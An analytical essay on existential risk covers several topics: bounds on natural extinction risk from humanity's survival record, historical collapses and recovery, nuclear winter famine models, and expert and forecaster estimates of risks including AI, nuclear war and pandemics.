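The value of surviving this century depends on how dangerous later centuries will be. Adding up known natural hazards, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and disease, gives a poor estimate of natural risk because it leaves out hazards that nobody has discovered yet. The survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years is better evidence, since it would be surprising if the species' yearly risk of extinction had been high. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this fact to set an upper limit on the natural risk in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*.

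They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate, μ, so that the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). If μ is 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−14.3), or less than one in a million. If μ is 1 in 87,000, it is e^(−2.3), or about one in ten. The first rate is almost impossible to reconcile with human survival, and the second is doubtful. A longer record gives a tighter limit:

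| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk that gives a 1-in-10 chance of surviving | Yearly risk that gives a 1-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are the chances of surviving if each rate is correct. They don't show how likely each rate is given that we survived, so someone with strong independent reasons to believe in a high rate could still believe in it. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a genus survives if any one of its species does, and several human species, including the Neanderthals, died out. Still, 1 in 870,000 per year is about 1 in 8,700 per century, close to Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural risks.

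### Why survivors may underestimate the risk

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that destroy all observers occur, because only a species that has survived can examine its own past. Suppose that each period has a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Humanity's chance of surviving a period is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, 0.05 of which comes from surviving an eruption. Survivors should therefore expect to find eruptions in one past period out of eleven (0.05/0.55), although the true rate is 5.5 times higher.

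Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this effect could undermine their limit. They supposed that early humans had to take a further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own history, and asked how likely a 200,000-year record would be among species that had taken that step. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bias is small. Even if the step would normally take billions of years, the limit of 1 in 14,000 loosens only to about 1 in 12,000, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. If extinction typically came within a thousand years, the few species that developed science would have done so very quickly, and their records would be far shorter than humanity's 200,000 years.

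The bias becomes severe only if science takes a long and almost fixed time to develop. If it always took 200,000 years, anyone able to study the record would find at least 200,000 years of survival in it, however high the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered such a fixed timescale implausible. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving that long is about one in 500 million (they give one in 200 million). If we accept that humanity could have been that lucky, we should also accept some chance that science could have developed early. The timing of related changes varied. Some African communities had art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

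The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argued that the record needs no correction. In the volcano example, the chance of surviving a given number of eruptions is the same whatever the underlying rate of eruptions. So once people know how many eruptions there were, their survival gives them no further reason to raise their estimate of the rate. Survivors tend to find few eruptions, but long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel. Thomas imagined a Martian whose own existence was never at risk. The Martian could use the Earth's record in the ordinary way, and people on Earth have the same relevant evidence.

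The same reasoning removes the correction from the extinction limit. People know that humans have survived until now and have developed science by now. Given survival until now, the chance that science has appeared does not depend on the extinction rate, so it drops out when comparing rates. Thomas acknowledged that this argument depends on contested views about how people should reason from their own existence. The dispute has little effect on the limit, because the corrected and uncorrected figures are close unless science takes a nearly fixed time to develop.

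Evidence from other species also helps in estimating the natural extinction risk to humans, because humans would be here to find it whether or not those species had survived. The highest of several estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per species per year. The fossil record also contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Both figures are consistent with that risk being low.

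The eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago is a more direct test. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) mentions a speculative hypothesis that the eruption reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. If humans had barely escaped extinction, other large animals should have suffered too, but most great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time. Archaeologists have also found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption.

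None of this sets an upper limit on the risk from new technology, because the method works only for hazards that have stayed the same or become less dangerous over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. By the same formula, humanity would have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long even if the yearly risk of extinction had been as high as 1 in 35. The record for engineered pandemics or advanced AI is even shorter.

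Some risks are partly natural. A new disease can spread by air travel, so modern conditions might make it more dangerous than any that early humans faced. The limit on natural extinction risk still helps in assessing such risks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that modern conditions would have to make natural disease at least 14 times more dangerous for it to pose an extinction risk above 1 in 1,000 per year. Under their strictest limit, the figure is 870 times.

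### How past societies fell and recovered

Humanity could survive and still lose civilisation permanently, so premise 2, that the loss would be permanent, needs different evidence. In *Theories and Models*, Roman quotes the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. By this definition, a society can lose much of its population without collapsing.

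Europe lost between a quarter and a half of its people in the Black Death and took roughly 150 to 200 years to regain its earlier population. England, where plague kept returning, took until the seventeenth century. But kingdoms, churches and universities carried on, the surviving labourers earned higher wages, and printing with movable type spread while the population was still low. According to *Environmental Health*, the Thirty Years War (1618–48) may have killed or driven away a third or more of the people in parts of Germany and Eastern Europe. Most German lands made up the loss within about a century.

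Disease, violence and forced labour may have reduced central Mexico's population by 80–90% in the hundred years after the Spanish conquest, although estimates of the original number vary widely. The region eventually became far more populous and technically advanced than before, so the catastrophe was recoverable by the standard of humanity's long-term prospects. But the Aztec state never returned, and much of Aztec society's loss was permanent.

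Some collapses did destroy skills. When the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BCE, the Greeks stopped writing for about four centuries. They then adapted the Phoenician alphabet, and nobody could read the old script again until 1952. The city of Rome shrank from perhaps a million people to some tens of thousands after the western empire fell, and did not reach a million again until the twentieth century. But the eastern empire lasted until 1453, and Greek and Arabic scholars preserved many ancient texts. In the southern Maya lowlands, people abandoned most of the great cities in the ninth and tenth centuries and never rebuilt them, although millions of people still speak Mayan languages.

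These cases suggest that people recover from very large losses of life, and that when a society loses important knowledge, someone else usually has it. *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025) uses a much larger set of cases, a database of more than 440 societal lifespans over 5,000 years. Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, calls large, hierarchical societies "Goliaths". In a review of the book, Ikenberry (2026) lists common causes of their collapse, including territorial overreach, inequality, corruption, environmental damage and poor leadership.

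Kemp also argues that collapse has often turned out better for the general population than for the richest 1%. If so, the fall of a state is a poor measure of human loss, and the time until another empire appears is a poor measure of recovery. The evidence is thin, though. According to Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026), Kemp is aware that 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the historical record. A database of societies' lifespans also shows only when they ended, not how long their people took to regain what they had lost.

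Kemp and Haydn Belfield both contributed chapters to an earlier collection of essays on collapse, and Belfield's covered recovery and existential risk. According to the collection's description in P2P Foundation's *How Worlds Collapse*, many of the mechanisms of collapse have stayed the same throughout history. This makes the past useful for seeing how a modern collapse might begin, but less useful for judging how one would end, since no society that depended on worldwide industry has ever lost it.

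### Whether survivors could rebuild industry

Time alone would probably not prevent a recovery. If Parfit's war killed 99% of humanity today, about 80 million people would survive. Growing a hundredfold, back to eight billion, would take them about 460 years at 1% a year, or 4,600 years at 0.1%, a more typical pre-industrial rate. Over 4,600 years, a natural extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 per year adds up to about 5%, and a risk of 1 in 870,000 to about 0.5%. These annual rates are upper limits drawn mostly from small populations with simple tools, so they are a reasonable guide to the natural hazards survivors would face if they learned to live as those populations did. Anyone who expects the survivors never to rebuild has to identify an obstacle that thousands of years would not remove.

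A shortage of easily mined fuel is the most serious potential obstacle to rebuilding industry after a collapse. Early industry used coal that lay close to the surface, and countries such as Britain have already burned most of theirs. But the world still has more than a trillion tonnes of known coal reserves, some of them in open-cast mines that survivors could work without deep shafts. Survivors could also make iron with charcoal, as Brazil still does for some of its iron, and use rivers to drive machinery or generate electricity. These substitutes could support some industry, but perhaps not growth as fast as coal allowed. Burning more of the easily mined coal would make recovery harder, so leaving some in the ground would help survivors rebuild as well as limit climate change.

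Metals would be less of a problem, at least at first. Miners now dig ore that is typically less than 1% copper, while the copper wiring in an abandoned city is nearly pure. Survivors could take steel from buildings and vehicles for generations, though much of it would eventually rust.

Survivors would inherit knowledge that their ancestors needed centuries to acquire. Printed books exist in millions of copies, and even a vague memory that germs cause disease, or that a magnet moving near a wire produces electricity, would save a great deal of time. Crops and livestock that people spent thousands of years domesticating would still be available. But digital records would become unreadable within decades, and many industrial skills, such as making a precise bearing or a working microchip, are held mainly by the people who practise them and can't be learned from a manual alone.

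History gives much better evidence about whether survivors could redevelop farming than about whether they could redevelop industry. People in several parts of the world began farming independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, so survivors who somehow lost agriculture would probably discover it again. Industrialisation based on fossil fuels began only once, in Britain, and spread from there. Eleventh-century China burned coal and produced iron on a large scale but did not industrialise. One case is too few to tell whether industry was likely to develop or needed unusual luck, although survivors would at least know that it was possible.

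The climate could make rebuilding harder. Farming developed in an unusually stable period, and carbon dioxide from fossil fuels will keep the Earth warmer for thousands of years. That would move the best farmland more than it would eliminate it. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, raises the opposite possibility, that growing snow and ice cover after a nuclear war could produce long-lasting ice-age conditions.

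Finally, survivors would inherit nuclear weapons. The world has roughly 12,000 warheads, and even a very large war might use fewer than half of them. Without maintenance, many of the rest would stop working properly within decades, because they contain tritium, half of which decays every 12 years. The knowledge of how to make them would last longer. A rebuilt civilisation might therefore destroy itself again, and its survivors would have less easily accessible coal with which to rebuild.

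None of these obstacles looks permanent by itself. Together they could delay recovery for a very long time, but the argument that survivors would eventually rebuild seems stronger than the argument that they never would. This conclusion is an inference rather than a historical finding, and it assumes that enough people survive the catastrophe to start rebuilding.

### Nuclear war as a test case

Nuclear war is the best-studied example. Explosions over cities would start large fires, and if these lifted enough soot above the weather, where rain cannot wash it out, it would spread around the world and block sunlight for years. Crops would fail in countries far from the war. In 2022, researchers combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would go hungry after six sizes of war. Three of their cases show the range, out of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the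 countries they studied in 2010:

| Soot in the upper atmosphere | Warheads used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes (India and Pakistan) | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes (India and Pakistan, larger arsenals) | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes (United States, Russia and others) | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

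In the smallest war, global calorie production from the main crops falls by 7% over the first five years. In the largest, cropland cools by up to nearly 15°C and production falls by about 90% after three or four years. The climate takes around a decade to recover.

The number of deaths depends heavily on what people do. The figures in the table assume that international food trade stops, that people have eaten all stored food by the second year, and that they eat half the grain normally fed to livestock. They also assume that each country gives some people enough to live on and everyone else nothing. If people instead ate all the animal feed crops, wasted no food at home and shared supplies equally around the world, there would be enough food for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot, the case for which the table gives 2.5 billion deaths.

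*Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* cites other research in which continued trade and rapid adaptation prevent many, potentially all, of the famine deaths. Adaptation could include hardier crops, seaweed and foods that need little or no sunlight. It recommends pilot field trials under simulated nuclear winter conditions, since a food source that works in a model may be hard to expand in a world at war.

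Other assumptions make the 2022 estimates too optimistic. The models leave out radioactive contamination, damage to the ozone layer, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, though countries hit by nuclear weapons would lose much of their industry. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports new modelling in which a relatively small war in the tropics damages the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia. This damage would expose the survivors' crops to more ultraviolet light as the sky cleared.

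The amount of soot is even more uncertain. The National Academies consider it more likely that a country would use about half its arsenal than all of it, and the largest war they propose for future modelling involves 2,000 warheads rather than 4,400. They found that the greatest uncertainties were how the fires would behave and how people would respond. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a long-standing split between university scientists, who generally expect severe cooling, and scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, who doubt that so much soot would rise high enough. Ross blames the laboratories' institutional interests, but those interests do not show which side is right about the smoke. A United Nations panel expects to report in 2027.

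Some people would probably survive even the worst case. *Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone across the very wide range of environments where people live, and left the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. In the 2022 models, the largest war still leaves enough food for more than a billion people. Wheat in Australia suffers little, and New Zealand does better than most countries. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself through a nuclear winter without foreign trade.

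CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026) announces a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, who is less confident. He says that estimates of deaths range from none to the whole population of the Earth, and he thinks that environmental damage and social breakdown together could kill nearly everyone. But even if only 1% survived, tens of millions of people would remain. Whether they could rebuild is a harder question, and no model of crops and climate covers it.

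### One connected world

Societies that recovered in the past usually had neighbours to learn from. The Greeks got an alphabet from the Phoenicians, and western Europe got back ancient texts from Constantinople and the Islamic world. If every region collapsed at once, no society would be left to supply what the others had lost. This is a good reason to take seriously Kemp's view that a modern global collapse would probably be long-lasting and worse than any before it.

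Connections can also spread the damage. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that food, water, energy and finance now depend on each other so closely that even a limited nuclear exchange could cause failures far from the fighting. David Manheim argues more generally that certain kinds of complexity make a society so fragile that they are themselves a catastrophic or even existential risk. On the other hand, a connected world can send grain to a country whose harvest has failed, help that isolated ancient societies often could not get. In the nuclear winter models, a manageable shortage becomes mass starvation when trade ends.

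Past collapses don't show which effect would be stronger, but they suggest that it matters whether any region keeps its institutions and skills. After a war in the northern hemisphere, New Zealand might still have universities, farms and mostly renewable electricity, although it imports all its refined fuel and much of its machinery. It could then help the rest of the world recover, as Constantinople helped western Europe. A pandemic that reached every country might leave no such region, even if it killed fewer people than the war.

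## Expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and projections of the risk

Humanity's long survival sets no useful limit on the risk from technologies that are only decades old, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. Estimates for this century range from practically zero to 95%, partly because the people surveyed and the events they were asked about vary widely.

### Early estimates

The first estimates came from individual authors. In 1996 John Leslie gave humanity a 30% chance of going extinct within five centuries, or about 7% per century if the risk is constant. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that civilisation had no better than an even chance of reaching 2100 without a serious setback. Rees's figure is not directly comparable with Leslie's, because a serious setback could be a recoverable catastrophe.

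In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. The medians for specific causes were 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons built with molecular nanotechnology, 4% for wars of all kinds and 2% for an engineered pandemic. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results with caution. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, and the poll did not reward careful answers.

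In 2020, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. The estimate is his own judgement and covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including permanent collapse and dystopia. He gave unaligned AI one chance in ten, engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made risks one in 30 each, other human-made risks one in 50, and nuclear war and climate change one in 1,000 each. Almost all of the total therefore comes from dangers with no historical record to estimate from. Ord said that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI. He also assumed that people would start taking the risks more seriously, and said his numbers would otherwise have been substantially higher.

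Molecular nanotechnology tied for the highest risk estimate in 2008, but Ord's table does not list it separately. Such estimates seem to reflect the concerns of their time as well as the evidence.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute made a more careful attempt with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 experts, some on particular dangers and some on existential risk in general, and 89 "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests about world events. Ezra Karger and colleagues described the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. Since nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, the organisers also rewarded participants for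 predicting each other's answers. This gave them a reason to think hard about the long-range questions, although skill at predicting other participants' answers may not carry over to predicting the future.

In the tournament, a "catastrophe" meant an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people remain alive. The table gives median probabilities by 2100. The experts in each row are specialists in that danger, except in the last row, which covers all of them.

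| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural hazards other than disease | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The experts and superforecasters agreed about the risk of extinction from natural hazards, where they could consult a long record. They disagreed most about engineered pathogens, and mainly about whether a catastrophic pandemic would lead to extinction. The experts thought a catastrophe of this kind was about four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but extinction a hundred times as likely. Dividing the medians suggests that the experts expected about one such catastrophe in three to kill nearly everyone, and the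 superforecasters about one in 80, though this is only a rough guide to what any individual believed. Research on whether isolated communities could survive an engineered pandemic would bear directly on this disagreement.

Months of discussion, with money at stake, hardly moved either group towards the other. Estimates also varied very widely within the groups, which the medians don't show. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of individual estimates for extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37%.

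One possible explanation is that the participants had too little time or interest to change their minds. The institute tested this with a smaller project, which Josh Rosenberg and colleagues described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks examining each other's reasons. Over that time, the worried group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The groups also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might bring their estimates closer, but even the best ones were expected to close only a small part of the gap.

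The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave about a 30% chance that AI would bring an outcome as bad as extinction or a severe decline in human welfare within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave about 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could become powerful enough to do this. The sceptics thought such a drastic change within decades needed extraordinary evidence, while the worried group thought the arrival of something more intelligent than humans was reason enough to expect one.

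### How accurate were the participants?

By 2025 some of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved, and the institute checked the forecasts against the outcomes. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had overestimated progress on some climate technologies, such as cheap hydrogen made with renewable power.

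These results weaken one reason for preferring the lower estimates, that the superforecasters were better forecasters, but they do less to support the higher estimates. The participants with the best short-range scores did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-range risk, and someone who underestimates how fast AI will advance can still be right that it will not kill everyone. However, a forecaster whose low estimate rested mainly on the belief that powerful AI was a long way off now has a reason to raise that estimate.

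Accuracy on short-range questions may be a poor guide to accuracy on extinction risk. Superforecasters earned the name on questions that mostly resolved within a year or so, and over such short periods forecasters are often right to expect little change. In a separate study of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5 to 25 years, Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can help over decades, but nobody knows whether predicting extinction is more like predicting nuclear proliferation or border changes.

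### Why surveys in the same year can look so different

In February 2026, people invited to a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Yet in another 2026 survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry.

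The 25% is a probability and the 3% is a share of people, so together they do not show that the field's leaders are alarmed and ordinary researchers unconcerned. If every researcher believed that AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction but worried more about surveillance or lost jobs because those seemed nearly certain, the share naming existential risk would be zero.

A survey that asked AI researchers for probabilities shows that they are concerned about existential risk from AI. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Other respondents estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%.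 Logically, the second probability cannot be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction. Describing how the disaster might happen probably made it easier to imagine.

The form of the answer can matter even more. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as a percentage, the typical answer was a few per cent. When they instead asked for odds of "1 in" some number and gave examples of rare events for comparison, the typical answer fell below one in ten million. Most people have little practice distinguishing small probabilities, and someone who types "1%" may only mean "very unlikely".

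The term "disempowerment" also makes the answers hard to interpret. One respondent at the 2026 summit put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that this need not make the future bad. Another would not have counted a future in which people deliberately handed power to successors who shared their values. Some of the answers behind the 25% therefore include outcomes that would not be existential catastrophes on the usual definitions. Statements by prominent individuals also refer to different outcomes. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, as giving more than a 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean much less than extinction.

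The choice of respondents would affect survey results even if everyone used the same words. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers think the risk is 30% and the other 900 think it is 1%, for an average of 3.9%. If 40 of the worried researchers and nine of the others go to work on existential risk, the median estimate among those 49 will be 30%, although nobody has learned anything new. One critic of the summit poll guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject, and complained that the organisers had circulated influential memos beforehand. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading them. The tournament had a similar problem, since about 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

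Specialists who were drawn to the subject by their beliefs may still be right. Doctors who specialise in a disease worry about it more than other people do, partly because they know more about it. AI researchers are self-selected too, since people who think that AI will end the world may well avoid building it. We cannot tell from these surveys how much of the specialists' higher estimate comes from knowledge and how much from the beliefs they started with.

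### The Lancet Commission's projections

In October 2026, a commission of 37 experts convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* compared threats of extinction with ordinary causes of ill health, as Mouzo (2026) describes in *Nuclear war and the malicious use of artificial intelligence*. Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, chaired the commission. It deliberately defined threats broadly, as the largest causes of future health loss that policy can change, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*.

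The Commission measured losses in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. According to Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026), the Commission considered hundreds of possible threats, drawing on historical evidence and a risk analysis of 204 countries and territories. For each threat it selected, it projected plausible best and worst cases from 2025 to 2100. The difference is the loss that policy could avoid. For climate change, the best case is warming of about 1.8°C and the worst is 4.4°C.

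| Threat | Avoidable loss by 2100, in billions of DALYs |
|---|---|
| Obesity, including poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 |
| Climate change | 1.89 |

COVID-19 caused about half a billion DALYs, so the figure for obesity equals about 46 such pandemics. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) lists the other eleven threats as air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, the collapse of international health aid, conventional war, alcohol, high blood pressure, natural pandemics, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing. Each could cause more than a billion avoidable DALYs. The figures overlap because one person's illness may result from poverty, smoking and polluted air together, so adding them up would overstate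 the total.

The Commission judged that only nuclear conflict, with the famine that would follow, and malicious AI could cause human extinction by 2100. It left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too improbable in that period. It also left out "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use, because nobody has made any and the danger cannot yet be quantified. The name "malicious AI" is misleading. *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) quotes passages from the report that include the use of AI to design plagues, but also the loss of control over AI systems whose goals conflict with human survival, which requires no malice.

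The Commission gives two probabilities that AI will cause extinction by 2100, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists. Anderson traces both to the 2022 tournament, and they match the figures in its table after rounding, so the Commission has not confirmed them independently. Participants made these forecasts before the release of ChatGPT, and the later check found that they had underestimated how fast AI would improve. The forecasts for nuclear war range from no deaths to fewer than 5,000 survivors. According to Cribb, the Commission concluded that both threats combine immense consequences with a probability much less than one, but described this conclusion as "tenuous".

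The choice between 0.4% and 3% could change where AI ranks. Suppose AI killed everyone in 2064, when the Commission expects the population to peak at 9.5 billion. Those people would each lose 36 years before 2100, or 342 billion life-years in total. At a probability of 0.4%, the expected loss is 1.4 billion life-years, somewhat less than the avoidable loss from climate change. At 3%, it is 10 billion, more than that from nuclear conflict.

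### What the Commission's measure leaves out

The ranking's largest omission is everything after 2100. On Bostrom's cautious assumptions, the future could contain another 10¹⁸ years of human life, so a 0.4% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 4 × 10¹⁵ life-years, about 170,000 times the Commission's figure for obesity. Dangers in later centuries would reduce this number, as in Thorstad's models, and someone who gives no weight to unborn people would reject it. But the cut-off at 2100 has much the same effect as a moral judgement about future people, which matters when the ranking is used to set priorities for existential risk. The cut-off also excludes later harm from slower dangers such as climate change, which the Commission thinks could threaten extinction in later centuries.

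DALYs count only lost health, so a smaller population can lower the total by having less illness and fewer deaths. Dockrill reports that better education reduces the projected burden partly in this way, by slowing population growth. By the same logic, the sterilising substance that Jonathan Schell imagined, which harms nobody alive but ends the human species, would greatly reduce the burden of disease. DALYs are a sensible unit for a health ministry deciding how to treat the people who will exist, but they don't measure whether it is good that people exist.

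The measure also gives a recoverable catastrophe and an unrecovered collapse the same score if both cause the same loss of healthy years by 2100. A permanent world dictatorship might not register at all if its people had excellent health care. The figures are incomplete even for ordinary threats. The climate change estimate, for example, covers direct harms such as extreme heat and air pollution, but omits displacement, drought and effects on mental health.

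A large avoidable loss also doesn't show where more money would do the most good. The gap between the best and worst cases for obesity may be wide, but closing it could require changing what billions of people eat. The Commission's figures combine the scale of a problem with how much of it policy might remove, but leave out what removing it would cost and how much others already spend. They also compare only threats that could be quantified. Leaving mirror life out of a table of DALYs was reasonable, but a danger too new to quantify may be a particularly good subject for research.

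### Setting priorities with untested numbers

Even waiting until 2100 would barely test these forecasts, because nobody could compare them after an extinction and survival would favor the lower forecasts only slightly. Someone who gave extinction a 1% chance gave survival 99%, and someone who said 6% gave it 94%. The ratio of 99% to 94% is about 1.05, so if humanity survives, a person who had found the two forecasters equally credible should trust the first only slightly more.

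Past accidents and close calls provide some evidence about the risk of nuclear war. According to passages Cribb quotes from the Commission's report, there were 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, or about one close call every three years. Converting this record into a probability requires a guess about how often a close call would lead to war. If one in 100 would, the chance of at least one nuclear war in 75 years is about 22%. If only one in 1,000 would, it is about 2.5%. Historians can investigate how dangerous each incident was, but the record leaves a wide range of probabilities. Estimating the risk of extinction also requires an estimate of the chance that a nuclear war would cause it.

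A funder may not need a precise figure, however. Suppose a foundation would pay for research on any danger with more than a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction this century. Superforecasters and experts both put AI above that line and asteroids and supervolcanoes far below it, so the foundation can decide on those risks without choosing which group to believe. It would have to choose for nuclear war and engineered pathogens, which experts put above the line and superforecasters put below it, and months of argument between the groups failed to resolve that disagreement.

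Averaging does not remove that dependence. The two groups who debated AI for eight weeks ended at 0.12% and 20%. Someone who gives the worried group only a 10% chance of being right should put the risk at 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. At a 1% chance it is about 0.3%, and at 50% about 10%. Most of each figure comes from the worried group's estimate, so the result depends mainly on how much the person trusts that group, and there is no forecasting record yet to settle how much trust is justified. A funder can reasonably conclude from such numbers that the danger from AI is worth investigating, but the numbers are much too uncertain to show that it deserves, say, exactly five times as much money as the danger from engineered pandemics.

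## Counts of papers, people and money

Counts of papers, staff and dollars can test part of premise 4, that the world spends too little on existential risk. In August 2012 Bostrom charted how many academic papers the database Scopus listed on various topics. He found it striking how little attention existential risk had received compared with less important subjects, and wrote that scholarly work on it, or even on human extinction alone, was rare. But he granted in a note that much academic literature bears on individual risks.

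Keyword searches are a weak basis for comparing how much research addresses existential risk. A search for "existential risk" or "human extinction" finds only papers that use those words. An astronomer who calculates an asteroid's orbit, a virologist who tests a smallpox vaccine and an agronomist who breeds frost-resistant potatoes may all reduce the risk without mentioning it. The search also finds unrelated papers, such as studies of the "existential risk" that an illness poses to a patient. A low count therefore shows that few people study existential risk as a single subject, but not that few people study its causes.

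### A map of the literature

Jehn, Engler and colleagues published the first systematic map of the field, *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, in 2025. In July 2024 they had searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for every document that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in its title, abstract or, where available, full text. They found 3,437 documents.

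They then sorted the documents by comparing their reference lists, a method called bibliographic coupling. Two documents count as similar if they cite many of the same sources, and a shared source counts for less if many other documents cite it too. For example, if 200 documents in the collection cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, any two of them gain 1/200 of a point for sharing it, while two documents that are the only ones to cite a study of seaweed farming gain half a point. A program used these scores to divide the collection into clusters, and the researchers dropped documents with hardly any links to the rest. After reading titles and abstracts, they also removed clusters on unrelated subjects. This left 1,105 documents, about a third of the original collection, in ten clusters.

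By this count, the field produced around 10 documents in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023, growth of about 23% a year. Even 150 overstates the number of papers mainly about these risks, because the count still includes some irrelevant documents and others that mention the terms only in passing. Climate change is one of the largest clusters, but only two documents in it discussed what an existential risk from climate change would be. In most of the papers on pandemics, "existential risk" was a general phrase for something very dangerous.

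However, 150 is far too low as a count of *relevant* research, as Jehn and colleagues themselves point out. The gap is easiest to measure for AI. A language model sorted the papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences by title and abstract. It classed 101 of those from 2023 and 744 of those from 2025 as AI safety research. The three conferences thus published about five times as many papers on AI safety in 2025 as the mapping study found on all dangers together in 2023. Many of these papers are about how to interpret the inner workings of a model or stop people from misusing it, topics that can be studied with little need to mention extinction. The boundary between safety and ordinary reliability is also blurred, so another classifier might give a rather different total.

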